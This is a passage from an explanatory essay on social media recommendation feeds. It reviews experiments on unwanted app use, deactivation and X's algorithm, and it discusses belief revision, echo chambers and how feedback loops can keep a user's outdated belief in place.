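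This doesn't mean companies should ignore engagement. Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, and when it is, a slightly more moreish feed can be better for the user, up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed available.

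A company can't tell from session lengths alone whether users think their time was well spent. It could ask them, although surveys produce far less data than clicks do. It could also check whether people come back. Instagram's engineers already treat daily active users as a core measure. In the model, this would give some warning, because users leave once their visits stop being worthwhile.

The model leaves out habit, so heavy use today doesn't make anyone want more tomorrow. It also leaves out the way real feeds adapt their content to the user during a visit. It concentrates on self-control, but Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. So people might also stay with a bad feed because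 they don't realise how it harms them, or because they have nothing better to switch to. Experiments are needed to show how much these omissions matter in practice.

### How much use is unwanted?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 experiment, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) reassessed in *Digital addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. The participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

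For three weeks, the researchers offered a random subset of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group, which suggests that part of people's use is habit. That isn't necessarily bad, because people also form habits of doing things they are glad to do.

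The other part of the experiment tested self-control more directly. The researchers randomly gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Using it was optional and unpaid, but 89 per cent of them did, and average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who were already using these apps exactly as much as they wanted would have had little reason to pay for a tool that locked them out.

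Allcott and colleagues then put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, together with the habits that compound them, accounted for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction that the limits produced. Both figures can be right, since people may set their limits too generously or override them. But the larger figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the smaller one was measured directly on people's phones.

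People also varied widely around the average. For 22 per cent of participants, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day, while for 13 per cent they added more than 100. When the researchers asked about phone use in general, about 42 per cent did not want to change it, and about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. So there seem to be many people like Martin and many like Ruth.

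Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. The original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022), also concluded that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. Users may therefore fail to avoid a feed like feed B, because they can keep going back to it if they expect each visit to be shorter than it turns out to be.

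These estimates may be too high or too low. The researchers counted web browsers as social media, although much browser use has nothing to do with feeds. They also guided participants through setting their limits, and they say that offering the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, the estimate rose when they adjusted the sample to match the American population, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020. The participants were all adults, with an average age of 34, so the results are not direct evidence about children.

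Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20.3 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People can use an app more than they would like and still be better off with it than without it.

### What users say about the posts they get

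Estimates of unwanted time don't show whether a recommender is choosing the wrong posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this by asking people about their own feeds. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

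The comparison with followed accounts matters because people choose whom to follow. If Ruth follows many angry people, she will see many angry posts under almost any ranking.

Overall, users rated tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) But they rated the engagement ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the engagement ranking selected more tweets that were hostile to the reader's political opponents. After reading the tweets it selected, users felt somewhat worse about those opponents.

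Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet users liked the ranked tweets barely more than the latest posts from accounts they followed, and they liked the ranked political tweets less. That fits the two-selves model fairly well, at least for politics. But engagement signals were still somewhat useful to Twitter, because users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones.

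Those ratings may have involved little reflection. Deciding in a few seconds whether one wants more tweets like this is more deliberate than pausing on a picture, but far less reflective than Martin's week without his videos. The participants came from a website for paid online tasks and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. X has since changed its ranking, although the 2026 study of users' values described earlier also found a mismatch.

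Milli and colleagues also worked out what people would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same twenty or so tweets by users' ratings. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Training rankings on people's stated preferences, as some propose, can therefore have drawbacks too.

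### What happens when people leave

Researchers have also paid people to give up a platform and then asked how they felt. In a study published in 2020, four weeks without Facebook improved a broad measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which academics and Meta employees ran together before the 2020 American election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

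The experiment covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

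These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical person from the 50th percentile on the emotional scale to just above the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, and leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect. Leaving Instagram had a larger effect on women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, while leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 most. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences are tentative and need further testing.

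But most participants who left stayed on their phones. Tracking data from some of them showed that about three quarters of the time saved on Facebook, and all the time saved on Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps such as TikTok and YouTube. It provides much less evidence about what would have happened if people had spent the time asleep or with their friends.

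For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks but allowed calls and texts. In the group that started first, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended. Participants' scores on a test of sustained attention improved by about as much as they typically decline over ten years of ageing. Their symptoms of depression fell by more than the average effect of antidepressants in earlier trials.

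These results are striking but have several problems. *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, where one of the researchers works, reports that only 57 per cent of participants installed the app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks. Pamela Ferdinand, a journalist who summarised the study, notes that those who kept to the block for at least ten days had better mental health and attention than the others before it began. Participants also knew that the study was about smartphones, which may have influenced their answers. People who complied only partly still improved, though by less, which supports the findings.

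The fall in depression, which the researchers report as 0.56, is also on a different scale from the 0.060 in the Facebook experiment, so we can't conclude that blocking the internet works nine times as well. The researchers calculated the 0.56 by comparing people's average change with how much those changes varied from person to person. Another much-repeated result, that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes (well-being, mental health and attention), is less impressive than it sounds. If the three scores were unrelated and each as likely to rise as to fall, about 88 per cent of people would improve on at least one by chance.

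People may benefit from using their phones less without giving them up entirely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) describes an earlier German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups felt better, but four months later the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down. The participants reported their own phone use, though, and people are poor at estimating it.

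The largest experiment found the smallest effects, which is a fair reason for scepticism, but a small average is hard to interpret. Leaving Facebook might help nearly everyone a little, or it might help a few people a lot and do nothing for the rest, and these possibilities call for different remedies. The two-selves model also isn't quite about well-being. Ruth might want to go to bed on time even if a month of doing so made her no happier. In the 2020 experiment with payments and limits, cutting down reduced people's reports of losing sleep and of using their phones longer than they meant to, but it had no clear effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

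These studies also don't show which part of an app is responsible. People who leave Facebook lose the ranking, the notifications, the advertisements and their friends' and relatives' posts all at once. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Necessary Evil*, mention a narrower experiment in which turning off autoplay shortened people's viewing sessions, although the participants disagreed about whether they wanted autoplay back. That disagreement matters because a feature can keep people watching simply by being good. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. They say that telling the two apart needs more research.

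### Why people stay on platforms they would rather live without

In the two-selves model, users who foresee that an app will make them worse off stop visiting it. But people may keep using an app they dislike because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this among American college students in 2023.

The researchers first measured how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests that students value these apps highly. The researchers then described a larger study that would pay all participating students at the same university to leave. The averages fell to $39 and $37, since an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it.

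Finally, the researchers asked what each student would pay, or would need to receive, for all the participating students, including themselves, to leave together. This time the students were willing to pay, on average $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Among active users, 60 per cent on TikTok and 46 per cent on Instagram would have paid something for this.

The students could have won or lost real money, because the researchers said they might carry out one student's choice. When asked why they used apps they would prefer didn't exist, students most often mentioned a fear of missing out. Someone in this position would like everyone to quit, but would rather stay than quit alone.

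A dislike of technology companies, or of seeing other people stare at their phones, probably doesn't explain the students' answers. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by running the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students valued these apps less when everyone would lose them together, but even then they wanted a substantial payment to give them up.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other people. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users approached agreed to join the deactivation study. Those who refused may have liked the apps more, but 39 per cent of the students who used Instagram and refused still said they would prefer a world without it. Students also live among people their own age who use the same few apps, so they probably feel more pressure than Martin does.

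A student who stays on Instagram to hear about parties may have excellent self-control and be choosing the best option she has, rather than having her attention captured. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that such traps can catch perfectly rational people. Acting on a considered preference also requires good enough options, and she lacks them because she can't make her friends leave with her. The company will still count her as a daily active user, and if it relies on return visits to check whether its feed is good for people, it will mistake her fear of missing out for satisfaction.

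## What it means to be kept from revising or giving up a belief

Students who stay on Instagram but wish it didn't exist know that something is wrong. Someone whose feed keeps an outdated belief in place may not notice a problem, because people rarely find out how hard a belief is to change until they try. Ruth has started trying to change her belief about gluten, now that her headaches are back.

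### Adding, revising and releasing

The dominant formal theory of how rational people change their beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody works out all those consequences, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as everything the person is committed to believing.

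A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Revision adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. Contraction, or release, removes p without adding its opposite. The encyclopedia illustrates contraction with someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel. The reader should stop believing that Cleopatra had a child, but has no reason to think she was childless.

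Levi's work also links revision to release. If ÷ stands for contraction, + for expansion and ¬p for "not p", then:

K revised by p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Before Ruth can come to believe that gluten doesn't give her headaches, she has to give up the belief that it does. Some later models let a person add the new belief first and resolve the contradiction afterwards, but they still have to give up the old one. Anything that makes a belief harder to give up therefore makes it harder to revise.

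Giving up a belief also matters when no revised belief replaces it. Evidence often undermines a belief without establishing the opposite. Ruth's new headaches, for example, don't prove that gluten never caused the old ones. For now, it may be most reasonable for her to have no view, though people may find that uncomfortable. *The preference for belief, issue polarization, and echo chambers* (Baumgaertner and Justwan, 2022) uses a model of a social network to show that a preference for holding some belief rather than none can be enough to polarise a community, even if its members hardly shut out opposing views.

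When beliefs conflict, logic alone seldom settles which one to give up. Ruth believes that gluten causes all her headaches and that she has eaten none for two years. If she has a headache today, at least one of these beliefs is false. She could decide that gluten was never the cause, that it is one cause among several, or that her soy sauce contained some. According to AGM, she should give up as little as possible, starting with whatever is least entrenched. Gärdenfors proposed that a belief's entrenchment should depend on how useful it is in inquiry and deliberation, not on how stubbornly it is held. A law of nature that explains a great deal is therefore more entrenched than a single observation.

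A belief can also become more entrenched without any change in what the person believes. The encyclopedia describes operations that move a sentence up or down the ranking but leave the belief set unchanged. The effect appears only when new information arrives. Weeks of gluten videos could entrench Ruth's belief in this way. A survey would find the same belief before and after the videos, but at her next headache she would be quicker to blame the soy sauce.

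AGM's most disputed principle, recovery, implies that when someone readopts a belief they had given up, all the beliefs lost along with it return too. If the reader later learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child, recovery would also restore the beliefs from the novel that she had a son and a daughter, which seems wrong. Likewise, if a good study persuades Ruth that gluten does cause headaches, she shouldn't automatically readopt every dietary rule she once based on that belief.

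### What counts as blocked revision

The theory can represent beliefs that a person never gives up. In one variant, called shielded contraction, a person can give up only the beliefs in a specified set and keeps the rest whatever happens. In another, the person accepts new information only if it belongs to a set of credible claims. Neither variant represents whether someone else helped make a belief fixed in this way.

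Blocked revision occurs when a system makes a person less able to revise or give up a belief that they would change on evidence they accept. The system may be an app or a group of people with rules about what members can say. Blocking comes in degrees because we compare the person's situation with how easily they could have changed the belief without the system. The evidence has to be good by the person's own standards, meaning the ones they use when nothing is at stake for the system. Ruth, for example, already accepts that getting headaches without eating gluten counts against her belief.

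Nobody has to persuade or deceive her for this to happen. She held the belief before she saw the videos, and the people who made them may all be honest.

A system can interfere with belief revision at four points. Counter-evidence may never reach the person, or it may reach them after someone has discredited its source. They may accept it and start to doubt, but stand to lose something by giving up the belief. Or they may have lost the habit of checking.

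Some arithmetic shows how differently these can work. Suppose Ruth is 80 per cent confident that gluten causes her headaches, which is odds of 4 to 1. A dietitian and a headache specialist then examine her separately, and both report that gluten isn't the cause. Each report is four times likelier if her belief is false than if it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives:

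new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Each report therefore multiplies her odds by a quarter. Her odds are 4 before the first report, 1 after it (a probability of 0.5), and 1/4 after the second (a probability of 0.2). Roughly, one report should lead her to give up the belief and two should lead her to believe the opposite, although there is no agreed probability at which a belief begins or ends.

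| What happens to the two reports | Each multiplies the odds by | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth gives them full weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| She distrusts both experts | 0.9 | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| Neither reaches her | – | 4 | 0.80 |
| She takes them as signs of a cover-up | 1.1 | 4.84 | 0.83 |

Asking Ruth how confident she was would hardly distinguish the last three cases, but sending her the reports would help only if they had never reached her.

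The multiplier of 0.9 isn't necessarily a mistake. If the dietitian tells every patient that gluten is harmless, the report is about as likely whether Ruth is right or wrong, and she should nearly ignore it. Whether the multiplier is a mistake depends on how she came to distrust the dietitian, and whether she would still do so if she looked into it.

### Counter-evidence that never arrives

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, calls a network an epistemic bubble if it leaves out relevant voices. This can happen unintentionally, as when people choose friends because they like them, then rely on the same friends for news. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear everything about the New York art scene, but might miss new developments in rap or his country's slide into fascism. Personalised filters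 add omissions that users can't see and so can't easily correct for.

People who knew exactly what was missing could correct for it. In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2022) model people who all receive equally good first-hand information, which some of them share selectively with friends. Everyone knows about the selective sharing and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their beliefs can still move apart if they misjudge the selection even slightly and the information is poor enough. Ruth is in a similar position, since she knows her feed is selective but not how selective.

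Ruth also has little control over what the app doesn't show her. The philosopher Keith Harris uses "epistemic domination" for one-sided control over the evidence available to another person. Parents typically dominate their young children in this way, whereas partners who rely on each other for information each have some control. Ruth's relationship with the app is more like a child's with a parent, although her taps do influence what she sees. Such control doesn't always block belief revision, since parents often use it to teach children things they would otherwise get wrong.

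Nguyen argues that bubbles are fragile because their members have no particular reason to distrust the people they haven't heard from. If the two reports reached Ruth, she would probably believe them. Finding out how much counter-evidence real feeds leave out requires experiments.

### Sources that someone has already discredited

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. To belong, people must share certain core beliefs, including some that justify distrusting everyone else. He builds on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of conservative American media such as Rush Limbaugh's radio show. Limbaugh's attacks on the mainstream media gave listeners a reason to dismiss a critical report before they heard it. Nguyen thinks echo chambers can form around almost anything, and believes he has seen them around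 vaccines, parenting, CrossFit and particular diets.

Members of an echo chamber may hear plenty from outsiders. Several studies have found that people on the left and right visit many of the same news sites, and some researchers have concluded that worries about echo chambers are exaggerated. Nguyen replies that such findings are evidence only against bubbles, since visiting a site doesn't require trusting it.

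Contrary evidence can even strengthen an echo chamber. Believers in the Pizzagate conspiracy theory thought a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child trafficking ring. One of them, Edgar Welch, went there with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up. Members of his online forum decided he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of the conspiracy. The last row of the table represents this kind of reaction, in which people who hear the evidence become more confident than they would have been without it.

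A speaker can discredit evidence before the audience hears it. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, describes cases where a speaker makes a claim and warns that others will offer evidence against it, implying that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. For example, a man in one of Ruth's videos might tell her that doctors will deny that gluten causes headaches, but that he knows it does.

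Begby argues that it can be rational to accept such a warning. If Ruth has good reason to trust the man about gluten, she also has good reason to trust his assessment of all the evidence about it, including what her doctor will say. Once she expects the doctor to disagree, the disagreement should do little to change her mind, because it doesn't surprise her.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning itself gives hearers almost no reason to dismiss the disagreement it predicts. If a stranger tells you that it is two o'clock but that other people may say it is four, you should trust the stranger less than if you had heard only the time, because you have learned that people disagree. A law professor who warns that others will defend a court ruling may deserve more trust than a pundit, but she deserved it before she gave the warning. If she warns that other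 law professors will disagree, she gives her audience a reason to doubt her.

Butzer accepts that the later testimony should move the listener very little, but only because the listener should already have taken it into account when warned about it. In Ruth's case, if the man convinced her that two competent people would examine her independently and disagree with him, she should lower her confidence to 0.2 straight away. Begby's best reply is the case of a listener who has good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the opponent. Even then, the listener has learned that an apparently sincere person disagrees, and should become at least slightly less confident.

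Butzer seems right about what people ought to conclude, at least when the speaker only mentions the opposition. But a warning that doctors say the same thing to every patient would, if true, be a good reason to discount their reports, and Ruth can try to check it. Butzer also accepts that preemption often works as rhetoric, and this is enough to block revision. If Ruth would believe her doctor about anything else, and distrusts the doctor about gluten only because of a remark in a video, the video has made it harder for her to use evidence she would otherwise accept.

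Preemption can also be honest and useful. Begby argues that it can guide people through evidence too complex for them to assess alone, as when a nurse warns new parents about a convincing but mistaken article on vaccines.

### Beliefs that are costly to drop

Suppose Ruth hears both experts, believes them and is ready to change her mind. For two years she has posted wheat-free recipes, and several thousand people follow her for them. Her friends bake her separate cakes. If she drops the belief, she will have to explain herself to her friends and followers, and some of the followers will accuse her of selling out.

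None of this bears on what causes her headaches, so it isn't entrenchment in Gärdenfors's sense. The computer scientist Jon Doyle (2010) compares how hard beliefs are to change in two ways, by ranking how entrenched they are and by measuring the work a change would take, an idea borrowed from mechanics. A belief that isn't very entrenched can still take a lot of work to change. Ruth, for example, may think her gluten theory is weak and still find it hard to abandon.

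Much of this difficulty would exist without an app, since Ruth's friends would have noticed her diet anyway. Only the part that a system adds contributes to blocked revision, for example when it shows her old posts to new followers as if they were her current opinion. A group can make giving up a belief much harder. In the echo chambers Nguyen describes, members who give up a core belief lose their place in the community, and he cites evidence that people join partly for the sense of belonging.

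Showing people the same belief over and over also makes it harder to give up, because they have to reject it again each time. The repetition may also persuade them to believe it again. Nguyen borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein of someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper and treats each copy as further evidence that the headline is true. He adds the example of a dieter who chooses trusted friends because they believe in the Paleo diet, and is then impressed that they all agree about it.

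A recommender can put Ruth in the same position. After the two reports, her odds are 1 to 4. Her feed then shows her four more people whose headaches stopped when they gave up wheat, and she treats each story as twice as likely if gluten causes her own headaches. Her odds double four times, from 0.25 to 4, which brings her probability back to 0.8. But the feed would have shown her those videos based on her viewing history whether or not gluten affected her, so each one should have left her odds roughly unchanged.

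### Losing the habit of checking

So far, Ruth has received evidence without looking for it. AGM also covers only this case, since it describes how people should respond to new information but not whether they should seek it. Yet people correct many of their beliefs by looking something up or trying an experiment. Ruth, for example, could eat bread for a fortnight and keep a diary.

*There is no fresh air*, by Carey and Ventham, discusses a worry, traced to Eli Pariser and Kenneth Boyd, that closed information environments make people complacent by removing what would prompt them to learn more. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, similarly fears that AI systems that steer people's choices on a large scale could inhibit the way people learn for themselves and find the truth. Both are arguments about what might happen, and neither measures whether people check their beliefs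 less than they used to. If people do check less, the harm could spread well beyond one topic. Videos about gluten may protect one belief, but someone who has stopped checking will also keep mistakes that no video mentioned.

Nguyen thinks that people in bubbles are often to blame for failing to look further when the information is freely available. That is fair to someone who doesn't bother to check a second website, but less fair to someone whose app has for years answered questions before they had time to ask them, or who now leaves the checking to a chatbot.

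### A sect member, a scientist and a voter

For example, a sect might teach that the world will end on 1 June. On 2 June, one member accepts that the date has passed without the world ending, and he has begun to doubt the leader. But the sect employs him and owns his flat, and his wife would have to shun him if he left. His revision is blocked because the sect makes it very hard for him to act on evidence he accepts.

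Someone who grew up in the sect is a harder case. Nguyen describes a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She is curious and diligent, and investigates every new source, but she uses what she already believes to judge which sources are honest, so she becomes more confident the more she investigates. She isn't lazy or closed-minded, so it would be unfair to blame her.

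If a member of a group believes strangers about medicine and train times, and doubts them only on subjects the group has warned her about, then the group is keeping her from applying standards she already has, and her revision is blocked. If she trusts no outsider about anything, there may be no evidence she would accept, and the definition doesn't settle whether her revision is blocked. Settling it would require replacing her standards with someone else's.

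People in her position sometimes get out. Derek Black, whose story Nguyen tells, was the son of a neo-Nazi and a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At college almost everyone shunned him, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world. One story doesn't show how often this works, but it suggests that Black could accept some evidence once it came from someone he trusted.

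Scientists also keep theories despite contrary results, and are often right to. Suppose a physicist is 99.9 per cent confident in a well-tested theory, which is odds of 999 to 1. She then reads two independent reports of experiments that went against it, each four times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Her odds fall to about 62 to 1, so she is still 98 per cent confident. She gave the reports the same weight Ruth should have given hers, but she began with far better evidence. Five such reports would bring her to about even odds. She is not blocked from revising her belief as long as she reads the reports and would give up the theory if enough of them came in. She could become blocked if her laboratory fired people who published unwelcome results.

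Three weeks before an election, a voter who is tired of arguing tells an app to hide all posts that support the parties she opposes. This makes her less likely to change her mind, but hardly less able to, because she knows what she has hidden and can turn the setting off at any time.

Sheeks (2022) would still object. In *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, she argues that all bubbles and echo chambers are intrinsically problematic for anyone trying to know things, and that people should try to escape them even if the beliefs inside are true. The voter does give something up, and she would be unwise to assume that the other side has run out of arguments because she no longer hears them. But the decision is hers, and she may already have heard enough. The company begins to block her from revising her beliefs if it hides more than she asked it to, such as the news that her own candidate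 has been charged with fraud, or if it makes the setting hard to find again.

### Rational persistence and the critic's own beliefs

Everyone keeps beliefs despite some contrary evidence. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, Begby argues that even groups of reasonable people can grow more extreme. Begby says it makes sense to become more confident when others agree, and to look to people who have been right before for guidance. But people have to judge who has been right by what they already believe, so without being irrational, they come to put more trust in people who agree with them and less in those who disagree.

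All of this can be true of someone who is kept from revising a belief. Such a person can still reason carefully, as Nguyen's teenager does. But a person can also rationally keep a belief without being blocked from revising it, as the physicist does.

Carey and Ventham argue, more damagingly, that the usual definitions of an echo chamber fit almost every group. Members of a university chemistry department share core beliefs about science, repeat them daily and tend to dismiss anyone who rejects them. Even customers at a corner shop would probably mock a man who declared that money wasn't real. Carey and Ventham conclude that people need echo chambers and benefit from many of them. Nguyen himself says that if someone supports conversion therapy, he distrusts them on all social and moral questions.

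If they are right, showing that Ruth is in an echo chamber doesn't show that anything is wrong. Blocked revision is defined more narrowly, because there must also be evidence the person would accept and a system that hinders revision. Chemistry students can repeat an experiment and report that it failed, and nobody is keeping evidence against money from the shop's customers. Some ordinary families and workplaces will meet the definition, though the blocking will usually be mild.

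Whether a revision is blocked doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. A doctor who is sure that gluten is harmless can't call a patient's revision blocked just because the patient still avoids bread. Ruth's belief could be true and her revision still blocked, if the two reports would have led her to drop it and the app kept them from her. The app would then have saved her from a mistake by luck. So blocking doesn't always leave people worse informed, and hiding misleading claims may sometimes do more good than harm, though it still takes a decision away from the person.

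Critics can keep their own opinions out of the judgment by asking people in advance what would change their minds. Ruth might say that she would give up the belief if she had as many headaches in six weeks without gluten as in six weeks with it. If she runs the test and finds no difference, but can't let the belief go because her feed and her followers keep bringing her back to it, then her revision is blocked, judged by a standard she chose herself. She might reply that the soy sauce spoiled the test. She may be right, and she can repeat the test without it.

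## Whether recommendation feeds hold beliefs in place

While Ruth repeats her test without the soy sauce, her feed may keep showing her people who blame gluten, because of what she watched when she agreed with them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) points out that biases in such a feedback loop build up from one round to the next. When the system treats each reaction as a request for more, its recommendations can become more and more alike, a pattern known as a rabbit hole.

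### How a slight lean can take over a feed

Suppose a tenth of the videos in Ruth's feed are about gluten. She reacts to 30 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest, and each day the recommender sets the next day's mix in proportion to her reactions. Out of 100 videos, she reacts to 3 of the 10 about gluten and 18 of the other 90. Gluten therefore gets 3 of her 21 reactions, so it makes up 14 per cent of the next day's feed. In terms of odds:

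new odds = old odds × (0.30 ÷ 0.20)

| Day | Share of the feed about gluten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 8 | 74% |
| 10 | 86% |

Ruth is no more interested in gluten on day 10 than she was at the start. The same small difference in her reactions has counted ten times.

Suppose she begins to doubt the belief and finds gluten videos as interesting as everything else. She reacts to 20 per cent of both, so gluten videos stay at 86 per cent of her feed. Their share shrinks only if she reacts to them less often than to other videos. If she reacts to 15 per cent of them, their share takes seven days to fall below half and fourteen to return to about a tenth. If she watches them to argue with them, it may not fall at all.

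The accounts she follows can keep gluten in her feed even longer. Suppose half her feed comes from those accounts, and four in ten of their posts are about gluten. Then a fifth of her feed will be about gluten until she unfollows some of them, even if the recommender never suggests another gluten video.

In real feeds, people get bored and platforms deliberately mix in other material, both of which slow the process described in this example. People may also have a fixed underlying preference that limits how far their tastes shift. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which each choice moves a person's tastes towards the chosen item, but the fixed preference pulls them back.

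The loop doesn't always narrow what people choose, either. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the evidence on its wider effects as sparse and often contradictory. In the paper's simulation of shopping, individuals came to buy a wider range of items, while demand across all shoppers became concentrated on fewer items. Shopping is very different from politics or health, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every feed ends up like Ruth's.

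### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to one of two feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. X's algorithm ranked the "For you" feed, while the "Following" feed showed only posts from followed accounts, in chronological order.

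About three quarters of the participants (3,759 people) were already using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the other 1,206 had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and on in the second, by comparing people who switched with similar people who didn't.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
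|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Belief that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Negative views of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Conservatism on all policy and news questions | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of conservatism on these questions to about the 55th. The estimate for switching off is precise enough to rule out an equally large shift in the other direction. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards its opponents.

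Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological one, and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. If they went back to the chronological feed, they would still see much of what the algorithm had introduced them to.

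People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as before. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed similarly. In its model, people without the algorithm engage less and spread their attention more evenly, but only among accounts they already follow.

X's algorithm may have favoured conservatives for reasons other than their politics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an analysis of real users' Twitter feeds from February 2023, also found that the algorithm raised the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of others. But the pattern fitted two other explanations better than political favouritism. Those accounts may have posted more agitating material, which would be an example of the reaction loop, or they may have received attention from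 Elon Musk.

An important gap in the experiment, though, is that nobody switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The people who switched it off were a different group, who had already used the algorithmic feed for an unknown length of time, and nobody had recorded their opinions before they started using it. So the researchers inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two groups, without testing whether the same people would change back.

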